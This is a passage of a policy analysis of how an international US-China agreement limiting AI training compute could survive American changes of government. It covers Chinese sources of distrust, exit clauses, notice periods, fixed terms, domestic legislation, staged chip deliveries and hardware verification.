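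Expected exposure also depends on how likely each country is to leave or cheat. In the example, the democracy has a 0.3 chance of leaving at each election, so with 12 months' notice the expected exposure is 0.3 × 6 months, or 1.8 months per term. A country with a 3% chance of starting a secret breach in the same four years creates the same expected exposure (0.03 × 60 months). If that country's chance of cheating is only 1%, the democracy is the riskier partner. With no notice period, as in the Iran deal, the democracy's figure rises to 5.4 months, and the other country would need a 9% chance of cheating to match it.

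These figures assume that the departing state complies until its notice expires and that its partner starts responding on the day of the announcement. A government that secretly prepares for a year before giving notice could gain up to 12 more months, which would triple the six months of exposure in the top row. But a partner can also start preparing early if a candidate has promised to leave, as Trump did before abandoning the Iran deal. Some months of exposure are also less dangerous than others, because a state that has to hide its work may progress more slowly than one that has left openly.

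## Why China doubts a Western promise of AI restraint

The rival in these models worries mainly that a deal will end after an election. Chinese officials have complained about American treaty exits for years, but when they and Chinese scholars discuss AI, they mostly give other reasons for distrust. Their statements about treaties in general are therefore a poor guide to how they see an AI agreement.

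### What Chinese officials and scholars say about deals in general

The Chinese government has complained publicly about the American exits from the ABM and INF treaties, most recently in its 2025 white paper on arms control. Defense One's *China's Credibility Problem*, a 2019 American article mostly about China's own broken promises, reported that Chinese officials also often mentioned the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement, pointing out that the United States had abandoned both while China still adhered to them.

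In private, Chinese officials and scholars also seem to doubt future American promises. Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors diplomacy with China, met some of them in Beijing and Shanghai before the May 2026 summit. He wrote in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection of short essays by American and Chinese analysts, that they did not trust Trump to stick to his deals. They also worried that the "toxic political environment" in the United States could wreck even a solid agreement. Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought Beijing would offer little in return for American concessions on technology or Taiwan, because it expected Washington to start competing again.

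These are American accounts of Chinese opinion, but Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies made a similar point in the same collection. Su wrote that Trump might personally welcome Chinese investment, but that American politics made "any promises difficult to implement", a problem Putnam would call involuntary defection.

### What they say about AI

On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the new dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI globally. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. Xinhua reported no complaint about American reliability, but Guo had good reason to be polite because Xi had finished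 a state visit to Washington three days earlier.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects other statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries", and in July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" over AI. None of the quoted statements mentions American treaty exits. But MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, chose them to show that China was willing to cooperate, so it had little reason to include complaints.

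Scholars have been more direct about distrust. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In her China-US Focus essay *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she wrote that Chinese people widely see the American-led framework for AI as an exclusive club, and suspect that American talk of security hides a plan to contain China. In September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) traced the growing mistrust to sanctions, export controls and rivalry between companies. Neither essay mentions treaty exits or the next American election.

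Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted China and the United States to exchange safety information on equal terms. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao noted that Biden and Trump had both agreed to work with China on AI. He took this as a sign that Washington sees the need for engagement whichever party is in power. This is some evidence against the fear that an election will undo an agreement, but a new president can continue talks much more easily than keep an expensive limit.

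### The 2028 election

Trump cannot run again in 2028, so a new president will take office in January 2029, a little over two years after the Shenzhen summit. Xiao, Sun and Su do not mention this in their essays, though Chinese officials are surely aware of it.

If China accepted AI restraint in return for advanced chips, either American party might later undo the part of the deal it disliked. A Republican successor might see limits on American AI companies as a burden, as Trump saw Biden's reporting rule. A Democrat might be more willing to keep the limits but less willing to sell China the chips, since Biden introduced the chip controls.

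Hostility to China is also one of the few things the parties share. Werner noted that leading foreign-policy senators of both parties consider countering China the country's top priority. But he thought this view had little support outside Washington and that American politics was unusually unstable, so a successor might be friendlier than Chinese officials expect.

### A frozen lead and the chip controls

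China's best AI models are only some months behind those of the United States, but China has far fewer advanced chips. An agreement could make this gap permanent, depending on the type of limit it set.

Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese one uses 30. If each country promised not to exceed its own current level, the American lead in computing power would last as long as the agreement. If both accepted a cap of 100, China could catch up while American training runs grew no larger. A cap of 50 would also let China match new American training runs, though American companies would presumably keep the more powerful models they had already trained.

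Even an equal cap would leave China exposed if the United States withdrew. The United States would still have more chips, so it could start a much larger training run soon after leaving, and China might need years to match it. The chip controls lengthen that time, which makes American withdrawal more dangerous for China.

The controls themselves also create distrust. In her September essay, Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University noted that a US House committee had also advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to make allied countries' controls on chipmaking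 equipment match American ones.

The American controls on advanced chips break no agreement, and officials can reasonably argue that the chips have military uses. But the controls make it harder to persuade China that the United States wants mutual restraint, because it is already trying to restrain only China.

### Trust before agreements

Xiao wrote in her March essay that Western governments expect trust to grow out of rules, institutions and transparency, while Chinese diplomats more commonly regard it as a "precondition for cooperation". They may therefore see formal cooperation on a sensitive technology as too risky when neither side trusts the other.

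China has not always followed this principle. It signed the nuclear test ban alongside the United States and Russia without trusting either very much. If it always followed the principle, no inspection system could persuade it to sign, because inspections are meant for governments that distrust each other. Xiao does not apply the principle strictly herself. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she proposed building trust through small practical steps, such as exchanging methods for testing AI and rehearsing responses to accidents. She cited Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements, which the superpowers set up while deeply suspicious of each other.

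The principle may also be convenient, because a government that does not want foreign inspectors can say that the necessary trust does not exist yet, without saying what would create it.

### How much the exit record matters

The United States could remove some of these doubts, but not all of them, by finding a way to guarantee that it would stay in an agreement.

| Ground for doubt | Raised in the Chinese statements on AI described above? | Would a guarantee against American exit remove it? |
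|---|---|---|
| Record of treaty exits | No, only about other agreements | Yes |
| New president in 2029 | No | Yes |
| Frozen American lead | Yes, as a fear of containment | No |
| Export controls | Yes | Only if it also covered chip sales |
| Lack of trust | Yes | Partly |

These Chinese statements on AI do not mention the only two worries that a guarantee would fully resolve. This suggests that the record of treaty exits is not the main obstacle to cooperation on AI at present.

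It could still become important later. The Chinese scholars are mostly proposing small steps, such as emergency contact points, that would do China little harm if the United States walked away. They have not had to consider what would happen if China gave up a large training program and the next US president then left the deal. They are also writing partly for American readers, so it makes sense for them to complain about export controls, which Washington could still change, rather than about a treaty that ended in 2002.

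The American record of leaving agreements would probably matter much more in negotiations over a cap on training compute, because China would have to accept real limits on its own AI training in return for American restraint that might last only until the next election. China might also fear that the cap would lock in an American lead, and it might reject even a durable agreement if it disliked the terms.

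If Schmidt is right that exits mainly damage relations with fellow members, China should care most about the exits from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, since China never joined the ABM or INF treaties. But Chinese officials have complained about all four exits, and they seem to choose their examples to suit the subject, so we can't tell from their complaints which exits did the most damage.

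The Iran deal is probably the closest precedent for an AI agreement. China helped negotiate it, and the American exit exposed Chinese buyers of Iranian oil to sanctions. The United States left while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, so China could reasonably conclude that compliance would not protect a partner from an American exit. The American exits from the Paris Agreement harmed China much less and gave it a chance to look responsible by staying in.

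### The American mirror image

Some American writers fear the opposite, that the United States would keep an AI agreement and China would not. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank skeptical of arms control. They argue that China favors international controls because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make American companies obey, and because it is behind and benefits from anything that slows the leader.

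They also argued that inspectors could not verify compliance, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument. They wanted the United States to keep chips and chipmaking tools from China instead of negotiating.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, accepted the case for talks but warned the United States not to sign anything. It gave two historical examples of defection. Japan openly left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s after its rivals had spent years building fleets to fit the limits. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons program after signing the 1972 ban on such weapons. The institute thought the secret violation was worse because the countries that complied had no warning.

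Neither example fits an AI agreement very well. Japan gave two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934, so its rivals had time to prepare. Its government was also increasingly under military influence, so its withdrawal is poor evidence of a weakness particular to democracies. The biological weapons ban had no inspections, so it cannot show whether an agreement with inspections would fail.

Defense One offered more relevant evidence, from China's own record:

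- **Hong Kong.** China promised Britain that the city would keep its own legal system and partly elected government for 50 years after 1997, but increasingly restricted its freedoms.
- **South China Sea.** Xi said in 2015 that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of its artificial islands. China later put missiles on them.
- **Hacking.** Xi and Obama agreed in 2015 not to support the online theft of business secrets. Within months, private security firms were reporting violations.
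- **Trade.** China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but American governments of both parties have accused it of failing to meet commitments on subsidies, state-owned companies and intellectual property.

In these cases, China mostly kept the benefits of an agreement while departing from what it had promised, which supports Dodge and Hochberg's general concern. But only the hacking was really secret. Events in Hong Kong were public, and satellites photographed the islands. Xi's remark about the islands was also a statement of intent that did not legally bind China. None of the four promises limited a weapon that China considered vital, so these cases don't show what it would do under a strict AI treaty with inspections.

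Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China wants AI controls so that it can cheat also fits poorly with China's recent conduct. A government planning to cheat should be eager to sign agreements, yet China did not endorse the 2024 Seoul plan for military AI or the 2026 A Coruña declaration, and it has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal. The Seoul and A Coruña texts were not binding, however, so China had little to gain by getting the United States to sign them.

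Chinese officials say that China stayed in the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement after the United States left. Americans can answer that their withdrawals were mostly lawful and announced in advance, and that Russia had already broken the INF Treaty. Neither argument removes the other side's concern, because China could stay in an agreement and still violate it, and a lawful American exit could still leave China worse off than if it had never signed.

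Both complaints can be right. American law makes secret cheating difficult while an agreement is in force, as Dodge and Hochberg say, but it does not stop a president from ending the agreement.

### Talking despite the record

China took part in the first session of AI talks in September 2026 and agreed to another in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It would probably not have entered these talks if American exits had convinced it that no agreement was worth pursuing.

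Before the Shenzhen summit that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Xi said the key to keeping relations on track was "concrete action to implement the consensus" the leaders had reached, according to Xinhua. He could have been mildly hinting at doubts about American reliability, but he was speaking about the whole relationship, and diplomats routinely say such things.

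China's willingness to talk shows only that its distrust does not prevent cooperation in which it has little to lose. If a future president closes the new channel for AI incidents, China loses only a means of communication. A government could join such talks and still refuse to cap its training runs.

The trade truce between the two countries is a harder test, because breaking it would hurt. China agreed to reciprocal tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side, despite its doubts about Trump. An analyst quoted in Domino Theory's *Why the Latest U.S.-China Trade Agreement Might Hold for Now* said that China could answer American chip restrictions with restrictions of its own, creating "mutual deterrence". If America breaches the truce, China can soon block exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs. China will apparently make deals with a partner it distrusts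 if it can retaliate quickly, but it may not be able to make up a lost lead in AI that fast.

China's response to American chips may be the best evidence that it plans for reversals in American policy. Trump allowed China to buy the powerful H200, but it has ordered few. In the NCAFP collection, Hsiao attributed this partly to a concern that buying them would create new security vulnerabilities. China gives up useful computing power by turning down the chips, so this is stronger evidence than a speech. But China also wants customers for its own chipmakers and may suspect that foreign chips are insecure, and either motive could explain the small number of orders.

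The United States has so far made few promises of AI restraint that China could doubt. Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that Trump agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. But Trump has not promised to limit how powerful American AI becomes. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he told NBC that he and Xi both favored "minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum". According to BigGo Finance, he also said he opposed strong regulations to control and suppress "SI", or superintelligence, adding, "I won't allow that."

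China may not want strict limits either. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* doubted that China or the United States would give up dangerous uses of AI that help its armed forces or spies, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack. This difficulty would exist even if the United States had never left a treaty.

### Obstacle or bargaining position

China has not publicly linked its complaint about American exits to the AI talks, so the complaint is currently neither a major obstacle nor an important bargaining position in them. It would probably become both if the two sides were negotiating real limits. Iran's demand for a guarantee, for example, reflected a reasonable fear but also put pressure on Washington to offer more.

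China's demands would help show whether it feared that the other side would withdraw or only wanted leverage. If it feared withdrawal, it should be willing to make concessions in return for protection, such as a longer notice period or benefits that arrive early. If it only wanted leverage, it might cite American unreliability but ask for something unrelated, such as an end to arms sales to Taiwan.

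China's response to reversible limits would also help show whether it fears being abandoned. A government with that fear should accept limits it can lift as soon as its partner leaves, but refuse to destroy equipment or dismiss research teams. If China refused the reversible limits too, it would probably have some other objection, such as to inspections or to locking in its partner's lead.

The timing of China's objections could also help show whether they reflect real fear of electoral turnover or a bargaining tactic. Real fear should grow as November 2028 approaches, especially if a candidate who has promised to leave the deal leads the polls. Objections raised as a tactic would depend more on how the talks were going, and might disappear after an American concession on chips.

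None of these signs would be conclusive, because a clever negotiator could pretend to be worried. Internal Chinese documents would be better evidence. Vitaly Katayev's notes showed what Soviet officials really thought about the Krasnoyarsk radar, but outsiders read them long after the dispute was over.

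## Designing an AI agreement that outlasts a change of government

An American president cannot guarantee that the next one will keep an agreement, as Biden's negotiators had to tell Iran. A few remedies would make it legally or politically harder for a new government to leave. The rest are meant to limit what its partners lose if it leaves anyway.

### Does Senate approval make a promise last?

A foreign government might ask the United States for a full treaty. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 American agreements made between 1982 and 2012, using methods that medical researchers developed to study how long patients survive. Treaties lasted longer on average than comparable congressional-executive agreements, which need only a simple majority in each house. This may be because winning two-thirds of the Senate takes so much effort that only a president who is serious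 about an agreement will try.

Two critics doubted that Nyarko's method measured reliability. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had ignored how long each agreement was supposed to last. Many congressional-executive agreements are short by design. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan signed four agreements on sales of surplus crops, each replacing the last as supply and demand changed. Cooperation continued throughout, but Nyarko's method would count each expiry as the end of a promise. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, added that the official list Nyarko used does not record whether an agreement ended because the United States withdrew, the other country withdrew, or the two agreed on something better. Agreements that no longer matter can also stay on the list for years.

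These objections are convincing. Treaties stay in force longer, but that doesn't show that a partner is safer with one. Presidents left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties even though the Senate had approved them, and some scholars whom Swaine cites think treaties are easier for a president to leave than agreements that Congress has approved by statute. Foreign governments also seem to care less about the form than one might expect, since Swaine found few cases in which they insisted on a Senate vote. The Senate, not the Soviet Union, demanded that SALT II, a 1979 agreement on nuclear weapons, be a treaty. For an AI agreement, 67 Senate votes would be useful mainly as evidence that part of the opposition accepted it.

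### Laws that a president cannot repeal alone

Congress could also write the limits into American law, for example by forbidding companies to train any model above the agreed cap. If a new president withdrew from the agreement, companies would still have to obey the cap until Congress repealed the law. Repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, because 41 senators can block most bills with a filibuster. Passing the law would also need 60 votes, which is fewer than a treaty needs.

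A hostile president could weaken such a law by granting exemptions or rarely inspecting data centers. Congress would also have to decide when the cap should lapse, since the United States would not want to restrain itself after China had left. If the president alone could end the cap by declaring that China was cheating, a president who wanted to leave the agreement could easily do so. It would be safer for the cap to lapse only after a formal Chinese withdrawal, a finding by international inspectors that China had cheated, or a vote of Congress.

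In December 2023, Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. The provision, which the Democrat Tim Kaine and the Republican Marco Rubio sponsored as part of a defense law, also bars the government from spending money on an unauthorized withdrawal. A president who defied it would be in the weakest legal position under Justice Jackson's framework, because Congress has clearly opposed the act.

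No court has tested the NATO provision, and a court might again decide that nobody has standing to sue. The first Trump administration ignored a weaker law on leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The NATO provision also covers only withdrawal, so a president could stay in NATO and refuse to defend an ally. Similarly, a president could stay in an AI agreement and let American companies exceed the cap. That would at least breach the agreement, which could give China legal grounds to suspend its own obligations.

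### Support from both parties

The Senate's vote on the Kigali Amendment shows that a climate agreement can win support from both parties. The 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, requires countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor.

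Business interests explain much of this. American chemical companies had developed substitutes and wanted to sell them abroad, and the amendment will restrict trade with countries that stay outside it. Congress had already ordered a similar phasedown in a law that Trump signed in December 2020, so ratification added few requirements for American companies. Trump left the ozone agreements off his list of withdrawals in January 2026, although his administration had proposed delaying some of the domestic rules.

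A cap on AI training would be much harder to pass this way, because it would cost some of the country's most valuable companies a lot of money. Companies that make inspection equipment or secure chips would gain, but they have far less political influence. Cross-party support also protects an agreement only against elections. The landmine exits showed that even parties with little in common can jointly support leaving a treaty when they feel threatened.

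Bell, in *Building Resilient Negotiations with Democracies*, suggested that foreign negotiators could seek assurances from several political groups inside a democracy, but warned that its government might resent having its credibility doubted. Seeking such assurances would be especially awkward for China, since any American politician who privately reassured Beijing would probably be attacked for it at home.

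### Why states want a way out

Fewer governments might sign a treaty that they could not lawfully leave. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) argues that an exit clause works as insurance, because a government can sign knowing that it can leave if others do or if circumstances change. A notice period then stops other members from using the same clause to leave suddenly. Among the 86 agreements studied, notice periods were longer where members had more to gain by breaking their promises, as they would under an agreement to restrain AI.

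A long notice period may even attract members, since each accepts a delay on its own exit in return for the same delay on everyone else's. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) examined 619 environmental agreements in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. However, few of the agreements had them, and signing is a much smaller commitment than accepting a strict limit on a strategic technology. States also preferred the kinds of exit clause they had accepted before, which puts any new design at a disadvantage.

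Exit rights matter most to members that others can outvote. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found in *Insuring the weak* that international organizations created between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have an exit clause if they decided by majority or weighted voting than if they required unanimity. If the United States and China each had a veto over an AI agreement's rules, neither would need an exit right to escape unwelcome changes, but smaller members without a veto would. The two powers would probably still want a way out, because a veto would not protect them from an outsider that was catching up. Daßler and colleagues cautioned that exit clauses may make withdrawal more likely in the long run.

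### Fixed terms and renewal

A short agreement can sometimes support longer cooperation than a permanent one. Koremenos gave the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which raised prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to expand and wanted flexibility. Both sides could accept a fixed term followed by renegotiation. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's share of the quota had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

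China is in a similar position to the African producers, because it expects to catch up and fears an agreement that would freeze the American lead. A fixed term would let it accept an unfavorable cap for a few years and then renegotiate. Koremenos argues that fixed terms work best when nobody can predict how the benefits of an agreement will change, and AI is especially hard to predict.

The weakness of a fixed-term agreement is that a new government can end it by declining to renew it, as Trump did with New START. A lapse could be more serious for an AI cap than for a coffee quota, because both sides might start racing, whereas the end of a quota might only lower the price of coffee.

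The starting date therefore matters. A five-year agreement that took effect in February 2029, just after an inauguration, would run until February 2034 and cover only one presidential election. The next president would have about a year in office before deciding whether to renew it. If the same agreement took effect in February 2028, it would cover the 2028 and 2032 elections and expire a few weeks after an inauguration.

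Bell proposed adding a minimum period during which no party may leave and a duty to renegotiate in good faith before withdrawing. Article 28 of the Paris Agreement shows that a minimum period may delay only the first successor government that opposes the agreement. A duty to renegotiate might help more, because a new leader could stay and claim to have improved the agreement. Trump, for instance, threatened to quit the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2017 but then accepted a revised version. A government determined to leave could still hold talks without intending to reach a deal.

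### Two proposals for an AI agreement

Finke considered a cap on the computing power used in training, as did Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They reached very different conclusions about how states should be able to leave such an agreement.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
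| Ground for withdrawal | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Duties of a state that leaves | None beyond giving notice | Give up or disable its large AI chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips |
| After exit | The state is free to train | Other members may still act to stop dangerous AI development |

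Finke would use the five years to set up an organization that proposes conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Either side could therefore leave after five years by refusing an extension.

Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Finke's concern is that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, could obtain enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and start building a data center. Members would need to be free to respond before it was finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would have no withdrawal clause at all.

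The four-month notice period favors a member that wants to leave over its partners. A cap on training does not by itself stop anyone from building data centers, so a government could finish a large one before giving notice. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months. A partner that started building only when it received the notice could be eight months behind when the cap ended.

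Scher and colleagues wanted to make this impossible. They work at MIRI and think a superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order required reports. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. They thought a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough.

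Under the draft agreement, a state that gave notice of withdrawal would have 12 months to show that it could no longer build dangerous AI systems. It would place its large chip clusters under approved control or permanently disable them. Members could still respond to dangerous AI work after the state had left, normally starting with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the state's facilities.

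On paper, this would remove most of the reason to leave. But a president who had won an election by promising to free American AI would be very unlikely to start by disabling the country's data centers, and the companies that owned the chips would fight the shutdown in court. The United States and China would also be the first members of the council overseeing the process, so if either left, it could help supervise the disabling of its own data centers unless the other members excluded it. Threatening force against either country would risk war with a nuclear power.

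Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to exit are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Their rules would probably work much better against a smaller country than against the United States or China, whose exit would matter most.

### What four or twelve months could mean

METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR has found that this length doubles every few months on its largely software-based tasks. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, in line with METR's recent estimates, the length grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months.

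| Notice period | Agreement or proposal | Growth in task length at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | New START | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | Finke | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | ABM and INF treaties | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | Scher and colleagues | 10 times |
| 24 months | European Union | About 100 times |

If the best models could complete 20-hour tasks when a state gave notice of withdrawal, four months of unrestrained progress would raise that to about 43 hours, and 12 months to about 200.

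These figures can support either a long or a short notice period. If the danger is that a member leaves and races ahead, 12 months' notice gives the other members much more time to prepare. If the danger is an outsider that is already racing, a member that has to wait 12 months to withdraw might see the outsider's models improve tenfold before it can respond.

The calculation illustrates the stakes but does not predict breakout time. METR's trend comes from companies that keep adding chips, staff and money, whereas a country leaving a long-standing cap might have to rebuild its research teams. It might also progress faster than the trend at first, if it had stored up chips and ideas. The trend measures success on software tasks, not military power, so a tenfold increase in task length does not make a country ten times stronger. A better estimate would start with the number of chips each side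 owned and how quickly it could put them to work.

### Smaller steps and faster release

A partner loses less from an exit if both sides carry out the deal in small, matched steps. Suppose China accepts a cap for four years in return for 480,000 advanced chips. If the United States delivered them all at the start, China could keep the chips and leave. If it delivered them all at the end, a new president could cancel the delivery after China had complied for years. If it delivered 10,000 a month, neither side could lose much more than a month's benefit from a sudden exit.

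Monthly deliveries would not protect China's larger investments. A company that had designed its products around American chips would still suffer if the supply stopped, as foreign investors in Iran would have if sanctions had returned. Monthly exchange also works only for things the parties can divide, and China could not dismiss a research team one month and get the same team back the next.

The agreement could also release the other members as soon as one gave notice, rather than when the notice period ended. This clause could let them prepare at once, for example by building data centers and moving chips, while everyone still obeyed the cap on training.

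A stricter version would let the other parties start training immediately while the departing state waited. With 12 months' notice, they would get a year's head start, enough for a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete if that length doubled every 3.6 months. This is probably too strong a deterrent, because no government would give notice on those terms. A departing government would be more likely to stop complying on the day it announced its exit, as the United States and Russia both did with the INF Treaty in February 2019.

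### Infrastructure that neither side can run alone

Technical controls could restrain a new government even if it ignored the law. Scher and colleagues describe three options that they left out of their draft:

- **Mutual off-switches.** American and Chinese officials could each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters.
- **Joint licensing.** New chips would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their approval.
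- **Sites in other countries.** The host could seize or destroy the equipment if its owner left the agreement.

A government could eventually get around some of these controls by removing the locks or making new chips without them. Until then, the controls would work like a notice period that a president could not shorten by decree.

These controls would also create new dangers. With an off-switch, China could disable American AI during a crisis over Taiwan, or a hacker could do it at any time. Neither country's armed forces would accept that risk in systems they relied on. The controls might be more acceptable if they covered only the largest training clusters and left ordinary use of AI alone.

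Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research. One of the more promising was a secure processor attached to each chip, with a casing that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Until then, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras.

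### When a hard exit encourages cheating

Making exit harder reassures partners, but it also makes secret violation more attractive to a government that no longer wants to comply. Suppose this government would lose 15 units if caught cheating, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. Its expected loss from cheating is then 7.5. If it would lose 5 by leaving openly, it loses less by leaving. If the agreement raises that loss to 10, it loses less by cheating. If inspectors had an 80% chance of catching it, the expected loss from cheating would rise to 12, and leaving openly would again be the better choice.

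An agreement that is hard to leave therefore needs strong inspections. It may also bind the two sides unequally. If the United States is worse at keeping secrets than China, making it hard to leave would do more to keep the United States in compliance, while China would have a better chance of cheating undetected. American senators would be sure to raise this objection. Finke makes the related point that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

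The right terms depend on what inspectors can detect and who stays outside the agreement. Today, inspectors could not reliably detect a secret training program, and some capable countries might not join, so a fixed term and a fairly easy exit seem more realistic. Members could lengthen the notice period at each renewal as inspections improved and more countries joined. Strict exit terms like those of Scher and colleagues would become more plausible once each side could account for nearly all of the other's chips.
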